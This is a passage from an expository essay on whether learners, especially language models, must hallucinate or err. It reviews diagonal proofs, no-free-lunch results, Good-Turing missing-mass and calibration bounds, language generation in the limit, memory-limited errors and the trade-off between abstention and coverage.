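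They then list every model in some class at every stage of its training, as h<sub>0</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> and so on, and every possible string, as s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on. In a table with a row for each model and a column for each string, the diagonal contains h<sub>0</sub>'s answer to s<sub>0</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>'s answer to s<sub>1</sub>, and so on. If the correct answer to each string, f(s<sub>i</sub>), differs from the diagonal entry in that column, every model on the list is wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, f(s<sub>i</sub>) can be chosen to differ from the answers of all the models from h<sub>0</sub> to h<sub>i</sub>. Then h<sub>5</sub>, for example, is wrong about s<sub>5</sub> and every string after it.

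This argument applies to any single computable model and to any class of models that a program could list, which according to Xu and colleagues includes all existing ones. The model's design, training method and amount of training data make no difference. Declining to answer some questions helps only until the model answers one outside its training data, because there is a possible f that makes that answer wrong.

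The result has limits, some of which Xu and colleagues state. It applies to models that learn about f only from examples of questions and answers, so it does not cover a model that can also consult a database or use a calculator. They also list tasks that are beyond existing models, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2<sup>n</sup> such strings, more than a million when n is 20, and the models' running time grows too slowly with n to produce them all. As with the coded message, the failure comes from a limit on computation rather than from induction.

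Xu and colleagues also argue that hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world, since the real world includes their formal one. This does not follow, because the theorem proves that the models fail on some f, but not that the facts of history, medicine or geography match that f. Their claim that a model will hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver is better supported, provided that a "general problem solver" means a model expected to learn every computable f.

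Bowen Xu agrees that error is inevitable but rejects this way of proving it, for three reasons. The first is that the proof defines hallucination too broadly, as illustrated by the tester who keeps changing the answer to 1 + 1. This is a fair objection to the use of the word, but the function f constructed in the proof does not change during the test.

The second is that the proof needs infinitely many strings. Real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many. A training set could in theory contain them all, but in practice there are far too many. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>400</sup> sequences of a hundred words. Even in a finite world, as in the example of the eight cards, a learner can still be wrong about any case it hasn't seen.

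Bowen Xu's third objection is that questions rarely have a single correct answer, since different sentences can mean the same thing and "I don't know" should not simply count as wrong. A theorem that allows a set of acceptable answers avoids most of this difficulty. Suzuki and colleagues use such sets, and argue that the errors can still be made very improbable.

### Bowen Xu's open-world argument

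Bowen Xu's own argument does not involve a specially constructed f. It has three premises:

1. A language model is in effect a mapping from inputs to outputs, learned from a finite set of examples.
2. Many mappings fit the same examples and differ elsewhere, so no learner, human or artificial, can guarantee that its mapping will be right about new cases.
3. An intelligent system works in an open world, so its past experience may not apply to its future, and nobody can specify all its tasks in advance.

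He concludes that errors of generalisation are unavoidable. He needs the third premise because, as he accepts, errors can become rare in a restricted domain. An unfamiliar planet is an example of an open world, where a machine designed on Earth cannot count on Earth-like conditions.

Bowen Xu supports the second premise with a no-free-lunch theorem about optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem, though the theorem about supervised learning would support it more directly. The step from the premises to the conclusion is harder to justify. The premises show that a learner has no guarantee of success, but it may still succeed without one. To conclude that it will make a mistake, one must also assume that it will eventually meet a case that breaks its generalisation. This is very plausible for a machine that faces new tasks without end, but it is a claim about the world that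 logic cannot establish. Xu also says that the world cannot be wholly unstable, since no system could then adapt to it. The argument therefore depends on how much the world changes and in what ways, which the premises do not specify.

### Learning relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that some learning methods can be better than others even though every method fails somewhere. Their reason is that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model. A model here is a set of candidate rules that the user supplies and that expresses what the user assumes about the problem, so a language model is not a model in this sense. These methods can be judged by how well they do if the assumption is good.

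Suppose the player with eight cards knows that the dealer sorts by a single feature. There are six such rules, because there are three features and either value of each can mean "yes". After the five cards, only "red means yes" still fits. A method that picks the rule with the fewest errors so far will choose it and be right about all three remaining cards, while a method that picks the rule with the most errors will choose "blue means yes" and be wrong about all three. The first method is therefore better under this assumption, although the two have the same average accuracy over all eight sortings.

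Statistical learning theory provides similar guarantees when the assumption is less exact. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, explains the main one. For a suitable set of rules H and a large enough sample, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on the sample will, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfy

error of the chosen rule ≤ lowest error of any rule in H + ε.

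Both ε and δ can be made as small as one likes with a large enough sample. The guarantee holds whatever process generates the cases, as long as the examples and the new cases come independently from the same process. This condition fails in Bowen Xu's open world.

A set of rules is suitable if there is a limit to how many cases it can label in every possible way. This limit is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The six single-feature rules can label a big red square and a big blue square in all four ways, but they cannot label any three cards in all eight ways, because there are only six of them. So their VC dimension is 2. The full set of 256 sortings can label all eight cards in every way, so seeing some of the cards does not help with the others.

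A simpler set, in this sense, needs fewer examples. But the guarantee covers only how close the learner comes to the best rule in the set. If the dealer sorts by a complicated combination of features, a player restricted to single-feature rules may find the best of them and still be wrong half the time. Sterkenburg therefore concludes that the theory favours simple sets of rules only as far as prior knowledge of the problem allows.

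### Simplicity and universal induction

Some researchers hope for a learner that does not need a separate assumption for each problem. They start from a proposal that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In the proposal's simplest form, the learner combines the forecasts of all computable predictors. Each predictor begins with some weight, and after every digit the weight shifts towards those that gave that digit a high probability.

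The combined forecast is never much worse than any of its members. Let the loss on each digit be −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that a predictor gave it, so that a certain and correct forecast costs nothing and an even guess costs 1. If a member starts with weight w, then on any sequence

total loss of the combination − total loss of that member ≤ −log<sub>2</sub> w.

A member with a starting weight of 1/1,024 can therefore gain an advantage of at most 10 over the combination, however long the sequence is. If the sequence is computable, one member predicts it perfectly, and the combination's forecasts eventually become right too.

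This does not contradict Putnam, because the combination is not computable. If it were, his construction would produce a computable sequence on which it failed, but it succeeds on every computable sequence. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed a more elaborate version. A program can approach its underlying probabilities from below with better and better estimates, but Sterkenburg explains that this is not true of the predictions themselves. Anyone who uses the method has to stop calculating at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's construction applies to it. The ideal version can also fail on sequences that no program could produce.

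Supporters often present Solomonoff's method as a justification of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, because it can be written to give shorter programs more weight. Sterkenburg is unconvinced, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and a suitable language can make any chosen rule short. Moreover, the method succeeds on every computable sequence because it gives every computable predictor some weight, and it would still succeed if it did not favor short programs.

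Ebtekar and colleagues (September 2026) accept that simplicity depends on the language. They propose measuring how accessible a program is from what the learner already has, including existing software, texts and data. A program that can download a library with one command therefore counts as short. They then prove that another predictor can do substantially better than their ideal one only if its code contains information about the data that the ideal predictor lacks, such as next year's sports results. They consider this the only known answer to the problem that past experience cannot justify a bias, and cite evidence that the best AI systems roughly approximate such a predictor.

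Sterkenburg had already questioned that kind of comparison in March. With a suitable choice of language and limits on computing, any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's, so calling a method one explains little. He grants that some neural networks seem to favour functions with short descriptions, but regards this as one particular bias, and why it would suit particular data still needs explaining. His objection seems right for a predictor that someone can run. The bound that Ebtekar and colleagues prove is still informative, because it limits how much worse the ideal predictor can do than realistic ones. It does not limit how often all of them are wrong, and Ebtekar and colleagues concede that their predictor may not be accurate.

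### Failure in some world and error in ours

Putnam's proof concerns learners that a computer could run, and nobody has shown that every human or animal brain is one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald likewise restrict the no-free-lunch theorems to fixed rules for drawing conclusions from data, which excludes informal human reasoning. But the claim that any learner can err does not depend on how the learner reaches its answer. When a person or a pigeon picks a pile for an unseen card, at least one way of sorting the cards fits the evidence but makes the choice wrong. Background knowledge can rule out some sortings, but error remains possible until it rules out every one that contradicts the answer.

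What the arguments prove is that for every learner L that generalises, there is a possible world w in which L makes an error:

∀L ∃w: L errs in w.

The statement that every such learner makes an error in the actual world, @, is different:

∀L: L errs in @.

The first statement does not imply the second, because a learner may not live in the world where it fails. Xu and colleagues prove more than the first statement for the models on their list, since a single f makes them all fail, but they do not show that this f describes our world. If the correct answers in a world are computable, some program computes them all. That program is itself a possible learner, and it would never make a mistake there, even if it ignored its training data. A real learner has to find such a program, or one close enough to it, from a finite number of examples.

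## How often a learner that goes beyond its data must err

A learner can use a finite sample to estimate how much the sample leaves out. Suppose it has read ten sentences that each state someone's birthday. Five are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and two are about strangers who appear once each. The learner can estimate the chance that the next such sentence will be about somebody new by taking the share of sentences about people who appear exactly once, which is two in ten, or 20 per cent. Alan Turing devised this method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

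The method works because each sentence in the sample can stand in for the next one. If we remove one of the ten at random and look for the same person in the other nine, we will still find Einstein or Curie but not a stranger, so the removed sentence is about someone new two times in ten. The eleventh sentence is related to the first ten in nearly the same way, so its chance of being about someone new is also about two in ten.

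The Good-Turing method estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the cases that a sample has not yet shown. If case i has probability p<sub>i</sub>, then after n independent observations

expected missing mass = Σ p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>

expected share seen exactly once = Σ p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>

The exponents differ by only one, so the two sums are almost equal when n is large. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) cites proofs that the estimate is very likely to be within roughly 1/√n of the true missing mass, whatever the probabilities are.

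A learner can get a new case right, as the card player who favours colour does when the dealer sorts by colour. The missing mass therefore gives a minimum error rate only if the cases the learner has seen do not help it with those it has not seen.

### Calibration and unseen facts

Kalai and Vempala make that assumption for facts such as what a certain Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday. In their simplified setting, an unchanging source supplies n independent documents, each with at most one such fact and no falsehoods. A language model learns from these documents and then produces its own, without a prompt. They add three conditions:

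1. False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones.
2. Given the training documents, all the statements that they do not contain are equally likely to be true, and the source is expected to produce them equally often.
3. The model is calibrated, or nearly so.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. For a model that produces statements, Kalai and Vempala group together the statements that it produces equally often. The model is calibrated if the source produces the statements in each group, on average, just as often as the model does. They measure departures from this by

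miscalibration = ½ Σ<sub>B</sub> Σ<sub>x in B</sub> | g(x) − p(B)/|B| |

Here g(x) is the probability that the model produces statement x, B is a group of |B| statements, and p(B) is the probability that the source produces one of them. A calibrated model scores 0, and no model scores more than 1.

Suppose the missing mass is 20 per cent. A model that only repeated statements from its training documents would produce them more often than the source does, so it would not be calibrated. A calibrated model has to give about 20 per cent of its probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and almost all of them are false, so almost all of that 20 per cent goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

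hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

M is the Good-Turing estimate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n.

The minimum therefore depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches occur only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The titles of academic articles usually appear many times, for example in CVs and indexes, so the theorem does not imply that a model must invent them. Models still do, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. The theorem also does not cover facts that follow a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523. More text would lower the minimum only if it reduced the share of facts that appear once, and in many kinds of data that share stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

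Kalai and Vempala deny that their result makes hallucination inevitable. Developers usually train a model further after it first learns from text, and this can reduce hallucination but leave the model less well calibrated.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship by training very simple models, which generate each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film facts. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false outputs rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Miscalibration, which lowers the theoretical minimum for false outputs, also rose. The exact relationship varied considerably with the type and size of model, so the bound is a poor predictor of any particular model's error rate.

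Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating part of the training data. Repeating as little as 5 per cent of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40 per cent without making the models less accurate. This is good evidence that the minimum applies to calibrated models and that a learner can get below it by giving up calibration.

### From producing statements to judging them

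Kalai and colleagues extended the result to other kinds of error by connecting two tasks, producing valid statements and recognising them. They imagine a test called "Is It Valid?". Half of its items are valid strings of text from the training source, and half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely. The language model can act as the judge. If E is the set of plausible errors and |E| is their number, the judge calls a string valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem is

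err ≥ 2·err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

The table explains the symbols, using a model that knows nothing about one person's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| E | the plausible strings that are false | 364 wrong dates |
| V | the plausible strings that are valid | 1 right date |
| err | the probability that the model produces a string in E | 364/365 |
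| err<sub>iiv</sub> | the judge's error rate on the "Is It Valid?" test | 1/2 |
| δ | the difference between the model and the training source in how often they produce strings that the judge accepts | 0 |

Every date has a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all and is wrong only on the valid half of the test. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0, or 99.73 per cent, and the model's actual error rate is almost exactly that.

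The proof needs only a few steps:

1. Each half of the test counts equally, so twice the judge's error rate is the share of false items it accepts plus the share of valid items it rejects.
2. The model gives every accepted falsehood a probability above 1/|E|. If the judge accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, the model must produce those falsehoods at least a tenth of the time.
3. Suppose the judge rejects 30 per cent of the valid items. Strings that it rejects then make up 30 per cent of the source's output, and must make up about 30 per cent of the model's output too, give or take δ.
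4. The model gives each rejected string a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of that 30 per cent. The rest consists of errors.
5. Adding the errors from steps 2 and 4 gives the theorem.

The argument then depends on δ being small. The first round of training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, the average of −log of the probability the model gives to the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which this loss would change if one scaled the probabilities of all the accepted strings up or down together. If δ were not close to zero, a simple rescaling would reduce the loss, and successful training should already have made that change.

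A program that repeats random training examples makes no errors but can have a large δ. It always produces strings from its training data, whereas the source does so only 80 per cent of the time if the missing mass is 20 per cent. When the possible errors outnumber the training examples, δ is therefore 20 per cent, which is enough to reduce the minimum error rate to zero. A program that always answers "I don't know" also makes no errors but has a large δ. A perfect copy of the source could have both no errors and a δ of zero, because it would also be a nearly perfect judge, but learning one would take an impractical amount of data.

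The theorem does not mention transformers or predicting one word at a time, but its minimum error rate can be calculated only if we already know how badly the learner judges validity. For spelling or grammar, err<sub>iiv</sub> may be close to zero, in which case the theorem requires no errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, states that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not. If a family of models cannot represent a pattern, as with the trigram models, the minimum applies to that family, and a different kind of learner could make fewer errors.

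### The minimum for birthdays

For arbitrary facts, where knowing other answers is no help, Kalai and colleagues can work out how badly any learner must judge. For any learning method, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E<sub>c</sub>| is the number of wrong answers to a question. The 2 stands for the two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N.

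Suppose the singleton rate is 20 per cent, each birthday has 364 wrong dates, and the model is calibrated, so that δ = 0. With N = 100 million,

err ≥ 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.180

so the model must give a false answer at least 18 per cent of the time. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls to about 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a practical method exists whose calibrated model stays below a certain error rate, so one can compare the two limits.

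| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate | Error rate a calibrated model can stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The minimum error rate rises with N because a larger sample makes the Good-Turing estimate more certain, not because models get worse with more data. For very large samples, the theorem approaches the familiar rule that a 20 per cent share of singletons means a 20 per cent error rate.

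The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If a text mentions Einstein's birthday 800 times and 200 other people's once each, the singleton rate is 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent, although nearly everyone in the text appears only once. Those 200 birthdays are used to estimate how often a question will concern someone the text never mentioned, and the theorem doesn't imply that the model gets them wrong. The theorem's error rate applies when users ask about each person as often as the training source does. They should expect more errors if they ask mainly about obscure people, and fewer if they ask mainly about Einstein.

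### Giving any probability to the unseen

Since these minimums depend on calibration, a model might avoid hallucination by giving calibration up. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under Kalai and Vempala's other assumptions this is not enough. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. The training data contain only truths, so a model that never innovates never hallucinates. The converse is almost true as well:

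1. Let U be the number of statements missing from the training data, and let K be the largest possible number of true statements.
2. All the missing statements are equally likely to be true, so each is true with a probability of at most K/U.
3. A model that innovates gives some probability to at least one of them.
4. That statement is false with a probability of at least 1 − K/U, and if it is false, the model sometimes hallucinates.

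With a thousand truths and a million unseen statements, a model that innovates at all will therefore hallucinate with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. A second theorem concerns the rate. For any number d between K/U and 1, with a probability of at least 1 − d,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(dU))

With d = 0.05 in the same example, a model that devotes 10 per cent of its output to unseen statements has a 95 per cent chance of hallucinating at least 9.8 per cent of the time. Changing its strategy would not help much, because nearly all of its guesses are false if it spreads them over many statements, and if it concentrates on one statement, that one is probably false. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so adding more helps only if it leads the model to devote less of its output to unseen statements.

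The weak point is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out any pattern that a learner could have used. A fact here also means any statement that the source can produce, so if the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that could never appear there counts as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava tested a less artificial case by training simple models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new outputs closely matched the share that a human judge and several language models rejected. But the judges decided only whether each text was a review, so the experiment measured failures to imitate reviews, not falsehoods.

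Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under this assumption no learning method could ever discover anything, because any unseen statement it proposed would almost certainly be false. Yet they note that language models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, while the study was under way. The assumption therefore does not hold everywhere.

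They replace it with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling. Each is true with a probability between two limits, α and β. Let γ be the average probability for the frontier statements that a model actually produces. Then

expected true frontier statements ÷ expected false ones = γ/(1 − γ)

The model makes one discovery for every falsehood when γ is 0.5, and nine when γ is 0.9. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on data with different shares of one-off facts, then asked them for chemical formulas and DNA changes with specified properties. They counted an answer as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result published after the models' knowledge ended. Models trained on a larger share of one-off facts consistently made more discoveries. The missing mass thus limits how much a model can discover as well as how much it invents.

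The frontier is closer to ordinary induction than the birthdays are. Suppose a fifth of the past tenses a child needs belong to verbs it has never heard in the past tense, and 95 per cent of these past tenses are regular. A child who always adds "-ed" to these verbs will get 5 per cent of that fifth wrong, or 1 per cent of the total. The missing mass is 20 per cent, but the rule gives the right answer for most of it.

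### Validity and breadth

Another group of theorems does not assume equal probabilities. It goes back to E. Mark Gold, who in 1967 studied a learner that sees only correct examples. An opponent secretly chooses a language from a known list and reveals its sentences in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. A "language" can be any set of strings, including all true statements on some subject. Gold asked whether the learner could eventually settle on the right language. His results and Dana Angluin's show that it cannot for most interesting lists.

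Suppose, for example, that the language is either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some limit upwards, where the limit is 0 or any negative whole number. If the lowest number so far is −5, a learner that settles on "from −5 upwards" will be wrong if −6 appears later. A learner that settles on "all whole numbers" will never see an example that contradicts this conclusion, even if the language does stop at −5.

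Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, showed that producing new members of a language is much easier than identifying it. In the example, the learner can keep naming positive numbers it has not yet seen, because these belong to every language on the list. They proved that for any list of languages that can be numbered, some method eventually produces only valid new strings, whatever order the opponent chooses. If the true language is on its list, such a learner goes beyond its data forever and, after some point, never errs, which is a counterexample to the claim that every learner that goes beyond its data must keep erring at some rate.

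It pays for this by leaving things out. A learner that keeps to positive numbers never names an unseen negative one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a learner could have both validity and breadth, meaning that it would eventually be able to produce every unseen member of the language and nothing else. In the example it cannot:

1. The opponent reveals numbers from 0 upwards. The language may stop at 0, so a learner with validity and breadth must eventually limit itself to exactly those numbers.
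2. Once it has done so, the opponent reveals −1 and continues with numbers from −1 upwards until the learner has extended its range to match.
3. The opponent does the same with −2, −3 and so on forever.
4. The opponent has now revealed every whole number, so the language was "all whole numbers". But the learner's range was too narrow again and again, and it never settled on the right one.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that the same conflict arises for every list on which Gold's learner fails. Their theorem covers a large class of programs, including any that write one word at a time. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently reached similar negative results. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extends the conclusion to all the formal definitions of breadth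 in that earlier work.

Those definitions are demanding. Kalavasis and colleagues found that letting a learner omit a finite number of strings does not help if its output must also eventually stop changing. But Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, showed that a valid learner can still cover a positive fraction of the language. In the example, the positive numbers make up about half of all whole numbers if one counts outwards from zero. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) examines how broad a valid learner can be.

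Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner can achieve both validity and breadth for any list of this kind if it sees examples of what does not belong to the language as well as what does. The learner of whole numbers could then assume that every number belongs until it sees an example of one that does not.

These theorems do not show how often a broad learner must err. Kalavasis and colleagues count a model as failing if it can produce even one invalid string, however improbable. The distinction Suzuki and colleagues draw between possible and frequent errors applies here too.

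In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) measure how often a learner must err. In their main example, a learner has to choose between two models. One produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and ½, and the other produces numbers spread evenly between ½ and 1. In one half of the range every number counts as a fact, but in the other half only a large set of scattered numbers do. The training examples come equally from both halves, and any finite sample looks like scattered points in both, so the learner can't tell which half contains only facts. However the learner chooses, there is a case in which it has at least a one in three chance of picking a model that produces falsehoods practically all the time, when the other model would have produced almost none.

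That result depends on having only two models to choose from. A learner that can build its own model could copy its training examples and make no errors, but it would not generalise. Wu and colleagues prove that a learner can generalise with an error rate as low as one likes if it has enough examples and knows that the facts belong to a family of sets with a finite VC dimension. A learner cannot do this with arbitrary facts, because no limited family of patterns contains them.

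### Errors from limited memory

The missing mass disappears if the learner has seen every fact. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that errors can remain even then. They study a "closed world", in which everything outside a known list of facts counts as false. The facts follow no pattern and are very rare among the plausible statements. The learner has only to recognise which statements are on the list, but it has limited memory. If it accepts every fact and also a fraction q of the falsehoods, it needs at least

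log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits of memory per fact

With ten bits per fact, for example, the learner must accept at least one falsehood in 1,024. It can also save memory by rejecting some facts. But unless it rejects everything, the memory it needs to avoid accepting any falsehood grows without limit as the number of possible falsehoods increases.

Log loss scores a learner's confidence and heavily penalises confident mistakes. Guo and Li prove that, even under this score, the best strategy for a learner with too little memory is to give every fact the same high confidence, and a fraction of the falsehoods exactly that confidence too, rather than to become unsure. No confidence cut-off can then separate those falsehoods from the facts.

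Guo and Li tested this by training small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Storing the list exactly would take about 58 bits per string. The models stored roughly 2 bits for each of their adjustable numbers, and one model had exactly one such number per string, so it stored only about 2 bits per string. As the theory predicts, the models gave some strings that were not on the list the same high confidence as those that were. They needed only about 12 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Guo and Li then trained an existing language model on 10,000 random numbers or real ISBNs, the codes that identify books. Its earlier training made it learn faster but did not measurably improve the balance between memory and error.

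These errors come from storing the evidence too imprecisely. They are not errors of induction under the definition adopted earlier, because the learner's evidence settled every case. Someone who saw only the learner's answers could not tell such an error from an invented birthday.

### What would have to hold for a brain

None of these proofs depends on the transformer, but they apply to people and animals only if brains meet their other conditions. The condition about calibration is harder to meet than it looks. Someone who thinks a stranger is equally likely to have been born on any day of the year has made no mistake, but an error comes when a language model picks one of those dates at random and states it. Kalai and Vempala note that the same model can both predict text and produce it, although the two tasks have different aims. For example, a phone that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna"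 is making a useful prediction, even if the user had a salad.

The calibration theorems apply to people only if their assertions follow the frequencies of what they hear, even on subjects they know nothing about. A brain could make well-calibrated predictions without its owner speaking according to those frequencies. Most people say they do not know a stranger's birthday, and Kalai and colleagues suggest this is partly because making up birthdays soon leads to embarrassment. Someone like Henry, who has lost a memory and answers anyway, may come closer to meeting the theorems' assumptions, but one would still have to show that his answers follow the frequencies of what he has heard.

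Das and Srivastava's theorem does not require calibration. It would apply to a brain that produced statements it had never met and had no means of telling which were true. People produce new statements all the time, but they often can tell whether those statements are true. Somebody who says that there is a wasp in the jam may never have heard that sentence before, but can see the wasp. Having no means of telling is much more typical of guesses about strangers' birthdays than of perception or reasoning.

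It also does not fit most misapplied patterns, such as "goed". To calculate a minimum rate for those, one would need to know the missing mass, how many of the unheard verbs are irregular, and whether the learner could have recognised the irregular ones. Gold's setting is closer to a child's, if the child hears only correct sentences and never finds out which sentences are incorrect. But under the theorems about that setting, the child can avoid error by saying less than the language permits.

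The memory theorem is the easiest to extend to brains, because their memory is finite and people have to remember many facts that follow no pattern, such as names and telephone numbers. A brain that recognised such facts among a vast number of plausible alternatives would have to accept some falsehoods, forget some facts, or use more memory. To predict how often it would accept a falsehood, one would need to know how much memory it gives each fact and how it weighs false recognition against forgetting. The prediction would still be about how the brain stores what it has learned, not how it generalises.

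## Whether a learner can avoid error by declining to answer

A learner that says "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday makes no false statement. Abstention is therefore the strongest objection to the claim that error is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their example is a system with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which could give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8 and would decline to answer anything else. In a talk on this work, co-author Santosh Vempala said that nothing in principle stops later training from reducing hallucination to zero.

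The example works, but the system in it does almost no induction. It copies its answers from a list or deduces them from the rules of arithmetic. Its only induction is to assume that the list is still true, which is safe for the symbol for gold but not for the capital of a country. The system is therefore not a counterexample to the possibility claim, which covers only learners that generalise.

Bowen Xu rejects such a system because it no longer generalises. But he accepts that a model can avoid error by responding that it cannot answer when a question has no solution or would take too much computing to solve.

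Even a system that answers only from its records must recognise which questions they cover. If it accepts only the recorded wording, it will decline "What's gold's symbol?" although it has the answer. If it accepts other wordings, it must judge which differences matter, and it may answer "Au" to a question about the symbol for gold in heraldry. That judgement is a generalisation and can be wrong, just like the judgement of a program trained to catch another program's errors.

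### Error and coverage

Most useful learners answer some questions they have not seen before and decline others. A learner's coverage is the share of questions it answers. Suppose a calibrated learner faces 100 questions. It is 98 per cent sure of its answer to 50 of them, 80 per cent sure for 20, 60 per cent sure for another 20, and 10 per cent sure for the last 10.

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
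|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| 80% | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| 60% | 90 | 77 | 13 |
| 10% | 100 | 78 | 22 |

If the learner answers only the first 50 questions, it can expect 1 wrong answer instead of 22, but it also gives up 29 right ones. To be certain of making no mistakes, it would have to decline every question, because it is never completely sure of an answer. A learner that knew more could answer more questions and make fewer errors, so the trade-off applies to a given state of knowledge.

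If a learner can abstain, the missing mass implies only a minimum combined rate of false answers and abstentions. If 20 per cent of birthday questions concern people the training text never mentions, hardly any of the learner's guesses on those questions will be right, so it will answer falsely or abstain on almost all of them.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of error can approach zero even when "I don't know" does not count as acceptable. Their proof uses a program they call Rote Memorizer:

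1. Choose a length that few questions exceed.
2. Collect correctly answered questions until they probably include nearly every shorter question that people are likely to ask.
3. Store each question with its answer, and repeat the answer whenever the question comes up again.
4. Return a blank for anything else.

Blank answers may count as errors, but Rote Memorizer rarely has to give one. It is much like the database that Kalai and colleagues describe, but large enough to cover almost everything. It makes few errors because it rarely gets a new question, not because it generalises well.

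The method needs an enormous amount of data. For an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, the proof uses a sample of more than 10<sup>30</sup> examples. Suzuki and colleagues also show that in the worst case no other method needs much less, unless it assumes something about the subject. Without such an assumption, generalising is hardly better than memorising, which is the no-free-lunch problem again.

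Suzuki and colleagues conclude that practical problems with hallucination come from the data or the algorithm, and that diagonal proofs of inevitability do not explain them. They were answering a diagonal proof by Xu and colleagues, who acknowledge that it gives little insight into probabilities. But nobody could collect 10<sup>30</sup> examples, so Suzuki and colleagues' theorem does not show that a real learner can make its errors negligible.

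### What a program that never errs must leave unanswered

In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how many yes-or-no questions a program can answer if it must never be wrong. The program must always stop and respond "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

A standard construction shows that there is a limit. Call the program F, and ask it questions of the form "Does program x print 'no' when it receives its own text?" Another program, P, takes the text of any program and runs F on this question about it. P prints "yes" if F answers "yes", and prints "no" if F answers "no" or "I don't know". The table shows what happens when P receives its own text.

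| F's answer about P | What P prints | Correct answer | Outcome for F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | "yes" | No | Wrong |
| No | "no" | Yes | Wrong |
| I don't know | "no" | Yes | No error, but no answer |

F can avoid a mistake only by declining to answer, although anyone can find the answer by running P. Another program could answer the question correctly, but one could construct a question of the same kind that this program could not answer correctly.

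Imamura applies the same principle to mathematics. The usual axioms of arithmetic prove some statements and refute others. No program that always stops can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. A program that always stops and never errs must therefore decline to answer for some statements that the axioms prove or refute.

A program allowed to run forever can avoid this limit by searching through all possible proofs, answering "yes" if it finds a proof of the statement and "no" if it finds a refutation. It will never be wrong, and it will eventually answer every question the axioms settle. But if the axioms settle a question neither way, it will search forever and never answer "I don't know". Imamura proves that for harder sets of questions, even a program allowed to run forever cannot give every required answer without error.

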